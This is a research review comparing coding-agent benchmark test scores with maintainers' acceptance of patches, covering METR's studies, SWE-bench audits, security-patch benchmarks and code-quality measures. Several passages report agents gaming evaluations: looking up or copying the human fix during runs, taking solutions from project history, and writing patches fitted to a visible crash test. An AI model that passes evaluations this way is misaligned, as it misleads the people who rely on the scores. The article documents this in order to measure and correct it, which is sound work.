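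The chance of acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7 points. This rise could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67), and METR concludes that there is no evidence of an ordering effect. But the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 6 points per wave to a rise of about 9, and either could add up over several waves. METR also reports 329 patches in this regression, 17 more than the passing AI patches and the golden patches combined, and does not explain the difference.

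The main result does not depend heavily on counting failing patches as refused. When METR considered only AI patches that passed the tests, maintainers still accepted them less often than golden patches. Correcting for the valid patches that the tests had rejected in the small check gave similar results. The gap between test scores and acceptance appeared in all three projects. METR found weaker evidence that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores.

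### Reviews of newer models

The newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. By the time METR published, developers were already using stronger models, and The Decoder noted that the study did not include GPT-5.2-Thinking or Claude Opus 4.5. In a ranking that Willison reproduced, Claude Opus 4.5 passed the tests on 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified. METR's figures cannot be used to predict how many of those patches maintainers would accept, because the relation between test results and maintainers' decisions varied from model to model within the study.

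Joel Becker, who wrote the study with Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu and Nate Rush, expects such gaps to close quickly. According to The Decoder, he thinks AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a twofold to tenfold shortfall would not last long. Only another round of reviews could show whether acceptance by maintainers improves that fast.

No later study seems to have repeated METR's design with newer models. According to *Are LLMs not getting better?*, an online post about METR's results, nobody has measured merge rates as carefully for any model after Sonnet 4.5. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, lists no second maintainer review.

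*SecProbe* (2026) used a language model and human experts to grade more recent patches, all for security vulnerabilities. The model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated each of the 353 patches twice, independently, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the ratings differed by more than 20 points, a human expert decided whether the repair was complete. The experts received 41 patches and judged 29 incomplete, including 8 of the 100 patches that had passed the tests. The true number of incomplete repairs among those 100 could be higher, since no expert saw the patches on which the two ratings roughly agreed. The experts also did not have to decide whether to merge the patches, so the 8% is not an estimate of how many a project would refuse.

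Other recent benchmarks grade newer models against maintainers' standards that were written down in advance. More than 20 open-source maintainers helped build 150 tasks for Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* (June 2026), and a patch passes only if it meets every criterion that a maintainer would reject it for failing. Cognition, which develops coding agents itself, reports that even the most capable models struggle with this standard. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) applies a similar method to seven leading models on 100 tasks written by experienced engineers, and gives zero to any change that nobody should merge. No task was solved by all seven models. Maintainers did not give a blind verdict on each patch in either benchmark, so the scores depend on how well the written criteria cover what a maintainer would object to.

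## How often do the tests themselves give the wrong verdict?

Tests can misjudge a patch even when style and documentation don't matter. On SWE-bench Verified, they produce both false accepts (wrong code that passes) and false rejects (correct code that fails). In one close comparison with the human fixes, about 11% of passing patches were judged wrong. OpenAI found serious flaws in at least 16% of the tasks, and most of these flaws were tests that can reject a correct patch.

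### Why a wrong fix can pass

A developer who fixes a bug writes the test with one fix in mind. The developer understands the code and has reason to think the fix works in general, so the test only has to confirm it on an example or two and catch the bug if it returns. Someone else's fix may fail on other inputs that the developer had no reason to test.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, give an example from seaborn, a Python library for statistical charts. An issue asked that PolyFit, which fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, should cope with missing data. The human author tested this with values missing from both x and y. An agent built by IBM passed that test with code that begins like this:

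```python
y = data["y"].dropna()
x = data["x"].dropna()
if x.shape[0] != y.shape[0]:
    raise ValueError(...)
```

The first two lines remove the missing values from each list separately. If the lists then differ in length, the function stops with an error. The lengths matched in the human author's test, but they differ when only x has a missing value, so the user gets an error for exactly the kind of data the issue was about.

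Before language models could write patches, researchers in automated program repair, which aims to fix bugs without a programmer, had already found that tests can pass incorrect patches. GenProg, a well-known repair tool, took a program that failed at least one test and repeatedly altered it, favouring versions that passed more tests, in search of one that passed them all. Its published results listed 55 of 105 defects as fixed. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the patches and found correct ones for only 2 of the defects.

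For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the reported patches gave the right output even on the test inputs. Some of the tests had checked only that the program ended without an error code, not what it printed. The other 18 defects had patches that did give the right output on the test inputs, but for 16 of them every patch was still wrong.

Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed the tests, 104 were equivalent to deleting code or leaving a function early. If the tests barely exercise a feature, deleting it is an easy way to stop it from crashing. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, and it did slightly better than GenProg, with passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3.

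They also wrote tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again on those defects. It found no patches, so the stronger tests eliminated the false successes but did not lead GenProg to correct fixes.

*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) reports that wrong patches that pass the tests also outnumber correct ones among the candidates searched by two later repair tools, SPR and Prophet. Work summarised in *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) found that patches fitted too closely to a test suite often break functionality that the suite hardly covers, and that better coverage leads to better patches.

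GenProg's poor ratio does not apply to current agents, because GenProg had little but the tests to guide it, whereas an agent reads the issue and usually doesn't see the tests. But Qi and colleagues' diagnosis still applies: a test suite that works well for human developers may be too weak for an automated system with less context.

### Stronger tests for SWE-bench

Yu and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified. They ran each new test on the golden patch and on the agents' patches that had passed the original tests. Where the results differed, two researchers inspected the code. They found that 26 of the 500 tasks had inadequate tests. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for these 26 tasks, and the new tests showed that 92 (16%) were wrong. More than four-fifths of the wrong patches were for Django and the algebra library sympy, which METR's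 2026 study did not cover.

The program that reads the test logs also had mistakes. It sometimes mistook a line of description for the name of a test, so 271 of the 500 tasks had errors in their lists of tests to check. With the new tests and a corrected log reader, the number of wrong passes found rose to 169, across 45 agents.

That changed the scores only slightly. The top agent lost 7 of its 275 passes and dropped from 55.0% to 53.6%, level with the runner-up, which lost three. These are minimum figures, though, because a patch counted as wrong only if a generated test exposed its flaw, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

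A different approach is to check whether each passing patch behaves like the golden patch. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) did this for three agents in two steps.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human author edited, so the researchers first ran all the others too. On average, 7.8% of the passing patches failed a test that the golden patch passed, even after the researchers excluded failures that were only about coding conventions. For example, one Django task asked for session data to be encoded in an older format under a certain setting. An agent's patch passed the edited test files but failed an existing test elsewhere, because Django's decoding function for the old format could not read the patch's output. Running the full suite lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average.

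Next they had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from its golden counterpart, and repeated every test 20 times to exclude those with inconsistent results. They found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the golden ones. In one sympy task, a user had switched off automatic simplification and tried to create a point with the coordinates 1 and 2, but got an error saying that imaginary coordinates were not permitted. The human author corrected the faulty check. The agent made sympy skip the check whenever simplification is off, which fixes the user's example but also lets sympy accept points with imaginary coordinates.

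A patch that differs from the golden patch may still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of 77 such patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. They describe issue statements in the benchmark as under-specified. When an issue leaves a point open, as with the two versions of `forEach` in METR's 2025 study, nobody can tell which behaviour is wrong.

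About 11% of all passing patches are wrong, by an estimate that counts only patches that are certainly wrong, and this inflates the agents' scores by about 6 points. If the 51 undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be at least 28% (73/77 of 29.6%).

Both figures are far below the rejection rate in METR's 2026 study, where maintainers rejected about 60% of the patches that had passed the tests. An 11% rate of false accepts would account for about 6 of the 35 percentage points between METR's test score and its raw acceptance rate. The agents and projects differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that better tests would remove less than half of the disagreement.

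### Security fixes that only stop the crash

Security benchmarks often use a much weaker grader. The report of a vulnerability usually comes with a proof of concept, an input that makes the program crash, and the grader checks that the patched program no longer crashes on it. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how much this check misses. At Northwestern University they collected 112 security-related bugs from 84 projects written in C/C++, Go and Rust, and put every patch through three checks:

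- the crash input, run ten times
- the tests that the project had before the fix
- the tests that the project's developers added along with their own fix, which are the same kind of test as SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests

| Model | Crash stopped | Old tests passed | Developers' new tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
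| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7, the newest of the three models, produced 101 patches that stopped the crash, but 33 of them failed the developers' new tests. Nearly every patch passed the old tests, so they hardly helped to identify these 33.

One of the bugs was in PHP's `range()`, a function that lists the values between two endpoints. It crashed on some calls with endpoints of different types because the code wrongly treated both as text. PHP's developers corrected the condition that distinguishes text from numbers. A more defensive patch throws an error whenever one of the endpoints is not text. Both patches stop the crash and pass all of PHP's old tests. But the defensive patch rejects calls such as `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is meant to accept by converting the text to a number. Of the three checks, only the test the developers had added for that call distinguishes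 the two patches.

Le and colleagues also studied what happens when an agent can see the test that will grade it. For the 62 Go bugs, they showed Claude Sonnet 4.0 the crash test, which was a short readable program. The share of crashes it stopped rose from 69% to 95%. Most of this improvement did not carry over to the developers' tests, which the agent still could not see. The share of patches that passed those tests rose only from 42% to 48%.

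They take a failed developers' test to mean that the patch departs from what the maintainers intended. That is clearly right for the PHP patch, but OpenAI's audits show that such tests can also require details that no bug report mentions. Some of the 33 patches may therefore be correct.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which does not use the developers' tests as its main standard, tested 11 agents on 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. The best three agents passed more than 97% of the tasks when the grader used only the original crash input. They passed 75 to 82% when the grader added further crashing inputs for the same vulnerability, and about half when it also ran the projects' unit tests and compared the program's results on harmless inputs with those of a reference fix. Across all 11 agents, grading with only the original crash input inflated the success rate by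 a factor of 1.83 on average.

An example from mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language, shows how a patch can pass the first check and fail the others. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler has to pack them into an array. For one kind of assignment, the compiler compared the argument count with the wrong number, so it did not pack a list of 15. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated the first argument as an array and read memory it should not have.

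The human author corrected the compiler. The agent instead added a check, at the point of the crash, that the first argument is an array. This stops the reported crash, but a similar assignment to an array instead of a string still reads invalid memory. If the first argument happens to be an array, the patched program continues with the wrong arguments and gives a wrong answer without warning.

Shen and colleagues chose only vulnerabilities whose cause lies outside the functions that were active at the crash, so patches of this kind were bound to do badly. Their figures therefore don't give rates for vulnerabilities in general. But such patches are common. On an older benchmark, the human fix for 92 tasks was outside those functions, and in 64% of these tasks the patch by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, changed code inside them and still passed.

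### Solutions that the model had seen or looked up

A model can also pass the tests because it already knows the human fix or finds it during the run, as happened in METR's 2025 study. Maintainers would probably accept a copied fix about as often as the original, so copying would raise both test scores and acceptance rates.

For SWE-bench Verified, there is direct evidence of memorised solutions. OpenAI had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks, and for at least some tasks, all of them could reproduce parts of the human fix or the exact wording of the issue. In the older vulnerability benchmark, Shen and colleagues found that 25% of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own. This is weaker evidence of memorisation, because a missing boundary check may have only one natural fix. In their own benchmark, Shen and colleagues tried to make copying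 harder by moving the vulnerabilities into newer versions of the projects and altering the surrounding code.

Agents that don't remember a solution sometimes retrieve it. In test runs that Le and colleagues describe, one agent found the original fix with a web search, one found a closely related fix in the project's recorded history, and one read the solution in a file that the researchers had left accessible. Le and colleagues consider searching the history reasonable, since a human developer would do the same. In *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, the password-manager company 1Password excluded 400 of 6,480 attempts (6%) because the model had gone looking for an existing fix.

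A model's memory can also hide a flaw in the tests. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that version 4.1 had introduced it. A model that did not remember this could have fixed the issue correctly and still failed the tests.

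### Tests that fail correct patches

OpenAI's audit, published in February 2026, examined the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

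The 59.4% amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Some press reports applied the percentage to the whole benchmark, which would make nearly 300 flawed tasks, but the audit doesn't support that because OpenAI chose tasks where such flaws were most likely. A test that rejects correct work makes a task hard to pass, so flawed tasks are concentrated among those that models keep failing. o3 consistently solved the other 362 tasks, so their tests evidently accept at least one good solution, although they might reject others.

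The 82 tasks divide as follows (the counts are calculated from OpenAI's percentages):

- In 49 of them the tests are too narrow. They demand a particular implementation and fail others that work just as well.
- In 26 the tests are too wide, and check for functionality that the description never asked for.
- The other 7 have various other problems.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. pylint comes with a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes, and a user complained that it ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that say what type a value should have. Given `a: str = None`, the diagram should show that `a` is a string. The human author wrote a helper function for this and named it `get_annotation`. The test file imports the function by that name, which appears nowhere in the issue:

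```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation
```

If an agent solves the problem without a helper of the exact name the test file imports, Python reports an error when loading the file and runs none of its tests. The agent scores zero even if its diagrams are correct.

The example of tests that are too wide comes from sympy. Its function `nthroot_mod` takes three numbers a, n and p, and looks for every x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. A user reported that for a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17, it missed the solution x = 0, which is valid because a leaves remainder 0. The agent gets only this report, but the human author's pull request also resolved two other issues with the function and extended it to values of p that are not prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues. According to OpenAI, models often fixed the reported issue correctly and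 then failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI's count is well above that of Brand and Denain, who estimated in June 2025 that only 5 to 10% of SWE-bench Verified was invalid. They looked at 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading agents could solve and found 14 of them invalid. Applying this rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark, and they reached 10% by extending it to tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved. OpenAI examined more tasks with more reviewers, who objected to 59% of them, compared with Brand and Denain's 35%. Brand and Denain meant to judge strictly, so leniency on their part probably doesn't explain the difference. The two audits covered different sets of hard tasks, and whether a test is fair is partly a matter of opinion.

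### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, also taken from the history of real projects. It withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had them reviewed in two ways. In one, agents ran the tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers judged each task, which gave 249 (34.1%). OpenAI sorted the flaws into four types:

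- Overly strict tests enforce details of the implementation that the task description does not specify.
- Underspecified descriptions leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Misleading descriptions point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

The first three produce false rejects. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites a task description that asked for one space when the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions was certain to fail.

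Low test coverage produces false accepts, and the two reviews differed more on this flaw than on any other. The engineers chose it as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents and the researcher chose it in 4.1%. Both figures could be too low because both reviews looked only at the 286 flagged tasks.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If no patch could pass a broken task, no model could have scored above 73% by the first count or 66% by the second. The leading model must therefore have passed some of the tasks that OpenAI considers broken, and these accounted for at least 8 points of its score by the first count and 14 by the second. Low-coverage tests could explain about 4 of those points by the first count and 9 by the second. To pass the rest, the model must have met requirements that the description omitted or got wrong,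 by inferring them from the surrounding code, by luck, or because it had seen the solution. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro in June 2026 after finding that some models had taken the solution from the project's history.

### Failures caused by the grading software

Sometimes a correct patch fails even though the tests are sound. Le and colleagues describe an agent that fixed a bug in Fiber, a web framework, and updated the project's tests to match, as good practice requires. The human author had edited the same test file. When the grader tried to add the human author's changes, they conflicted with the agent's, and the grader recorded a failure without running the new tests. Such conflicts occurred in as many as 32% of the cases in one complete run. The grader now restores the original test files before it adds the new ones.

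Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, found a similar fault in their own scoring of SWE-bench Verified runs. Their software missed changes that an agent had staged, meaning marked as ready to save in the project's history. This lowered some models' scores by up to 7 points, more than Wang and colleagues estimate for all false accepts combined.

An easy way to detect such faults is to grade the golden patch, the reference solution, which should always pass. Yang and colleagues had rebuilt the benchmark's software environments. The golden patch passed on 293 of 304 tasks for Django and sympy, but on only 78 of 106 for seven other projects. They dropped the tasks on which it failed. If they had kept those tasks, every agent would have lost points for failing tests that the golden patch also failed.

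### Would false rejects explain METR's gap?

METR's 2026 study counts failing patches as refused, so false rejects could make its gap too wide. In the study's own check, maintainers found a valid failing patch for only 1 of 27 issues (about 4%), which gives little cause for concern. That is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but the two figures don't contradict each other because they measure different things.

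| | METR's check | OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers examined | Patches that had failed the tests | The tests and descriptions of the tasks |
| Which tasks | 27 issues from projects in METR's study | 138 tasks from the whole benchmark that o3 often failed |
| What counts as an error | The tests rejected a patch that maintainers considered valid | The tests or description could make a correct patch fail |
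| Result | 1 of 27 issues | About 82 of 138 tasks |

When a task has unfair tests but the patch is bad and deserves to fail, the task adds to OpenAI's count but not to METR's. A patch can also do what the task asked but fail an unfair test and be too badly written to merge. Whether METR's maintainers would have called such a patch valid depends on whether they were judging its behaviour or the whole contribution.

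METR's sample is also very small. One case in 27 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 19% (a 95% confidence interval). The effect of a higher rate can be worked out from METR's averages: a test score of 58%, and an acceptance rate of 23% that METR divides by 0.68. If maintainers would also have accepted a share f of the 42% of attempts that failed the tests, the corrected gap becomes:

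gap = 58 − (23 + 42 × f) ÷ 0.68 ≈ 24 − 62 × f

| Share of failing patches that maintainers would accept | Corrected gap |
|---|---|
| 0% (METR's main analysis) | 24 points |
| 4% (METR's check) | 22 points |
| 10% | 18 points |
| 20% | 12 points |
| 39% | 0 points |

Even at the top of the confidence interval, half of the gap remains. To close it, maintainers would have to accept about two in five of the patches that failed.

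OpenAI's audit allows a more demanding test. Suppose that 16% of the tasks in METR's sample were flawed, and that the agents wrote working code for all of them but the tests failed it every time. This is surely too generous to the agents, and nobody knows whether METR's three projects have as many flawed tasks as the rest of the benchmark. Suppose also that maintainers would accept 40% of this working code, as they did with the patches that passed. METR's corrected acceptance rate would then rise from 34% to about 43%, and the gap would shrink to about 15 points.

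This leaves the test score at 58%. Repairing the tests would let the same working patches pass and, under these assumptions, raise the test score to about 74%. The gap would then be 31 points, wider than METR reported, because each of these patches would add a full success to the test score but only a partial one to the acceptance rate.

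## On which kinds of tasks do tests and reviewers disagree most?

Tests and reviewers probably disagree most about large changes to established projects, where maintainers want much more than correct behaviour and other people will have to extend the code. They should disagree least when the task is to reproduce behaviour that a program can check exactly. No study found so far varies these features one at a time. This account therefore combines evidence from separate studies, and parts of it are only plausible.

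The share of test-passing attempts that reviewers reject is more useful for comparing kinds of task than the gap in percentage points between test and reviewer pass rates, which is always small when agents rarely pass the tests. Reviewers rejected all four passing attempts in METR's 2025 study and about 60% in its 2026 study, so they disagreed with the tests more often in 2025, although the uncorrected percentage-point gap was wider in 2026.

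### Tasks where the tests are almost the specification

In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, an agent has to rewrite a command-line program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original, read its documentation and study example tests. If the documentation leaves a detail open, the agent can find the answer by running the original, so vague documentation does less harm than a vague GitHub issue.

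Epoch AI runs the new program on hundreds or thousands of test cases and counts the task as solved only if the output exactly matches the original program's in every case. The agent never sees some of these cases (34% on average), so it can't pass by storing a table of answers. A bug in the original would count as correct behaviour.

One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to rewrite it without AI, while Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed on an edge case in a rarely used command. They did not solve the task under the strict rule, although Epoch AI considers them near-perfect. A reviewer who cared only about behaviour would probably have been more lenient than the tests.

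According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 had the highest benchmark score, at 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs. The models have probably seen the original code in training, which may inflate their scores.

MirrorCode's tests measure only behaviour. A team that had to maintain a program written as one enormous function might reject it, but it would score the same as a tidy program with the same behaviour.

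### What may widen the gap

| Feature of the task | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Requirements that no test expresses, such as documentation, conventions and reuse of existing code | Measured: METR's reviewers recorded these as reasons for refusing code that passed |
| A large change | Partly measured: on larger tasks, tests leave more of the code unchecked |
| A mature project with strict standards | Plausible: acceptance varies widely between projects, for several possible reasons |
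| A vague issue | Plausible: individual cases show how it happens, but not how often |
| Code that others must extend | Partly measured: agents' code gets more complex and repetitive, but nobody has linked this to reviewers' decisions |

METR's two studies suggest that reviewers refuse passing pull requests more often when the task requires a larger change. Refusals were more frequent in the 2025 study, where the human patches averaged over 500 lines, than in the other, where they averaged about 17. The stricter rule on tests in 2025 doesn't explain the difference, because each of the four passing pull requests had at least two other problems. But the reviewers and projects also differed between the studies, and four refusals out of four are compatible with a true rate as low as 40%.

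Vague issues can cause disagreement in either direction. When an issue leaves a choice open, the tests may enforce one option, or they may ignore the choice even though a maintainer has a firm opinion about it, as with the `forEach` function in METR's 2025 study. Researchers could measure the effect by giving agents a short and a detailed description of the same task and having the same maintainers review the results.

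### Unneeded edits in passing patches

Reviewers prefer small, focused changes, and agents' patches tend to be larger than human ones. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined the extra lines in 7,660 passing patches that 18 models had written with GitHub's Copilot agent. The three Microsoft researchers split each patch into blocks of neighbouring lines, undid one block at a time and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

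On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human author. Of the extra edits, 61% were in test files, 13% were documentation and only 21% were program code. A maintainer may welcome the extra tests and documentation. Results differed on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five languages. The first row of this table is calculated from the study's totals.

| | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
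|---|---|---|
| Blocks per agent patch | 4.5 | 28 |
| Share of extra edits that are code | 21% | 58% |
| Agents' code blocks that the tests don't need | 11.3% | 20.3% |
| Human authors' code blocks that the tests don't need | 13.6% | 21.5% |

The last two rows are averages over patches. The share of code that could be deleted without any test failing was higher on the larger tasks than on the smaller ones, by a factor of about 1.8 for agents and 1.6 for humans. This is the best direct evidence that larger tasks leave more for a reviewer to judge, although the two benchmarks also differ in their languages and in how their tests were written.

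Unneeded code may be harmful. When Goel and colleagues ran the SWE-bench Verified patches on further inputs, 89% of the unneeded blocks they checked changed what the program did, for example by suppressing an error. A reviewer has to decide whether each change is an improvement without help from the benchmark's tests.

By this measure, agents write slightly less unneeded code than people on SWE-bench Verified. The result reverses under a second measure, which also counts a block as needed if it produces the same change in behaviour as the human fix. That rule favours the human patches because it uses them as the standard. The study therefore doesn't settle whether agents over-edit more than people. Also, no reviewer said which blocks should be removed.

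Models with similar test scores can leave very different amounts of unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of SWE-bench Verified and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4%, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task, compared with Sonnet's 0.34.

### The tests that agents write

A benchmark's hidden tests don't check the tests that an agent adds, although many maintainers require new tests. Goel and colleagues measured the quality of agents' tests by planting 1,962 small bugs in the patched code of 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68% of the bugs, compared with 46% for the projects' existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's tests.

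Agents' tests look much worse in ordinary pull requests on GitHub. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,882 pull requests by agents in Java and Python, and found that half of those that changed program code included no test changes. For merged pull requests, it also measured coverage, the share of changed lines that run during testing. The projects' existing tests covered 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. When agents changed tests along with code, coverage rose in 36% of the Java pull requests and 23% of the Python ones. Most of the remaining Python pull requests contained new tests, but these didn't run any additional lines of the agent's change.

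A test can also run code without checking the result. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, looked for assertions, which compare a result with the expected one. In 80.2% of 86,156 sets of changes to test files, they found only weak assertions or none. That figure overstates the problem, because an agent may edit a file that already has good assertions. Among newly created test files, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

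Unlike those two studies, *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people on the same projects, using 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories. Across all projects combined, pull requests with and without an agent's involvement changed test code about equally often (60.1% and 59.4%). Within the same project and for changes of the same size, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times higher with an agent. The combined figures hid this difference because projects vary in how much they test and how much they use agents.

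Milanese and colleagues also detected no difference in how well tests covered the changed code in the 95 repositories they could build. This suggests that low coverage comes partly from the projects and not only from the agents. But all of these pull requests had been merged, and developers had worked on them alongside the agents, so a maintainer may already have asked for the missing tests.

### How often real projects merge agents' work

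Most of the figures on real pull requests come from AIDev, a large collection of agents' contributions to GitHub. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), projects with at least 500 GitHub stars merged 61% of 11,048 closed pull requests from agents. Rates vary by agent and task. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), the average acceptance rate is 83% for Codex and 45% for GitHub's Copilot, and Codex does best on documentation, at 92%.

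Maintainers accept most agent-written documentation when it is the whole task, even though tests can hardly grade it. Agents seem to fail on documentation mainly when it is one of several requirements of a code change, as in METR's 2025 study.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that merge rates depend strongly on the task. At one stage in the projects' histories, they stayed high for well-structured work such as build configuration and were lower for more complex or uncertain work. These differences shrank as the projects matured, which doesn't fit the idea that mature projects are hardest on complex changes.

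These rates can't be set beside test scores to calculate a gap, because the studies have no hidden-test results for the same pull requests. They also have serious selection problems:

- People chose which tasks to give to an agent and which results to submit.
- Some pull requests had no independent review. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) began with 33,596 and kept 7,156 after requiring a decision, a permissive licence and a comment or review from someone other than the creator.
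- The data cover the agents over different periods, so a comparison between two agents may partly be a comparison between dates.
- Projects differ in their attitude to agents, and some don't accept agents' pull requests at all.

Acceptance rates vary widely between projects. *Merged, Not Measured*, which considers only performance fixes, groups projects by the share of earlier agent pull requests they had merged. Acceptance was 33% in projects that had merged at most 40% of them and 84% in those that had merged over 90%. Strict standards in the projects that merged fewer could explain some of this difference, but so could a policy against agents or the kind of work people give agents there.

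Selection can even reverse a result. Banik and colleagues found that strong test assertions went with 28% higher odds of merging after adjusting for the pull request's size, the project's popularity, the agent and the type of task. Before adjustment, the pattern was the opposite, with projects merging 59.7% of the pull requests with the strongest assertions and 72.6% of those with weak ones. The pull requests with strong assertions were much larger and went to more popular projects.

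### Code that agents have to extend

An ordinary benchmark grades a patch once and discards it, so bad structure never makes the next task harder. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a program from scratch and then extends its own code through a series of checkpoints, each with a new specification. The agent keeps its code but not the earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests.

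In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool has to find exact text and simple patterns in Python files. Later checkpoints add two languages, searches based on code structure, automatic corrections and finally three more languages. An agent that ties the first version closely to Python will have a lot to rewrite.

The researchers report three solve rates:

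- Strict: the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints.
- Isolated: it passes every test for the current checkpoint.
- Core: it passes the tests for behaviour that the specification explicitly describes or shows.

GPT-5.5 had the highest strict rate of the 15 models, at 14.8%. Its isolated rate was 28.1% and its core rate was 66.8%. No model solved any problem from beginning to end.

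They also measure two kinds of untidiness. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. Each function gets a weight:

weight = number of independent paths × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total function weight that comes from functions with more than 10 paths. Suppose a program has two functions, each with 4 paths and 25 lines, and a third with 20 paths and 100 lines. Their weights are 20, 20 and 200, so erosion is 200 ÷ 240, or 83%.

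Opus 4.7's work on another problem shows how erosion builds up. Its main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and from 13 paths to 92. It began with Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the end, the agent had replaced this with code of its own, which looks like this without an error check:

```python
if tok == "--data-dir":
    data_dir = argv[i + 1]; i += 2
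elif tok.startswith("--data-dir="):
    data_dir = tok[len("--data-dir="):]; i += 1
```

The two branches handle two ways of typing the same option. The agent wrote a similar pair for each of six other options instead of one shared function for all seven. This code can pass every test, but a maintainer who wanted to change how options work would have to edit it in seven places.

Two versions of the benchmark's results are in circulation. *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the head of a software company, describes the earlier one.

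| | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Problems and checkpoints | 20 and 93 | 36 and 196 |
| Best strict solve rate | 17.2% | 14.8% |
| Runs in which verbosity rose | 89.8% | 75.5% |
| Runs in which erosion rose | 80% | 77% |
| Human repositories for comparison | 48 | 473 |

In the current version, agents' code is 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as code in the human repositories. Its verbosity also grows faster, by about 1.4 percentage points per checkpoint, compared with 0.2 points per sampled commit (saved change) in the human projects.

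That comparison is inexact because no human developers worked on the 36 problems, and a checkpoint that adds a whole feature is not equivalent to the interval between two sampled commits. The researchers also based some of their 137 patterns on verbose code they had observed, so the measure may catch agents' habits better than people's. Verbosity is common in human projects too, and it rose over time in 68% of those with enough history.

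Verbosity and erosion measures also can't replace a reviewer. scikit-learn, whose maintainers took part in METR's 2026 study, has very low verbosity (9%) but more erosion than the average human project (41% versus 34%). The transformers library, a collection of AI models, is as verbose as agents' code because its developers keep a separate copy of similar code for each model.

### Do falling solve rates show decay?

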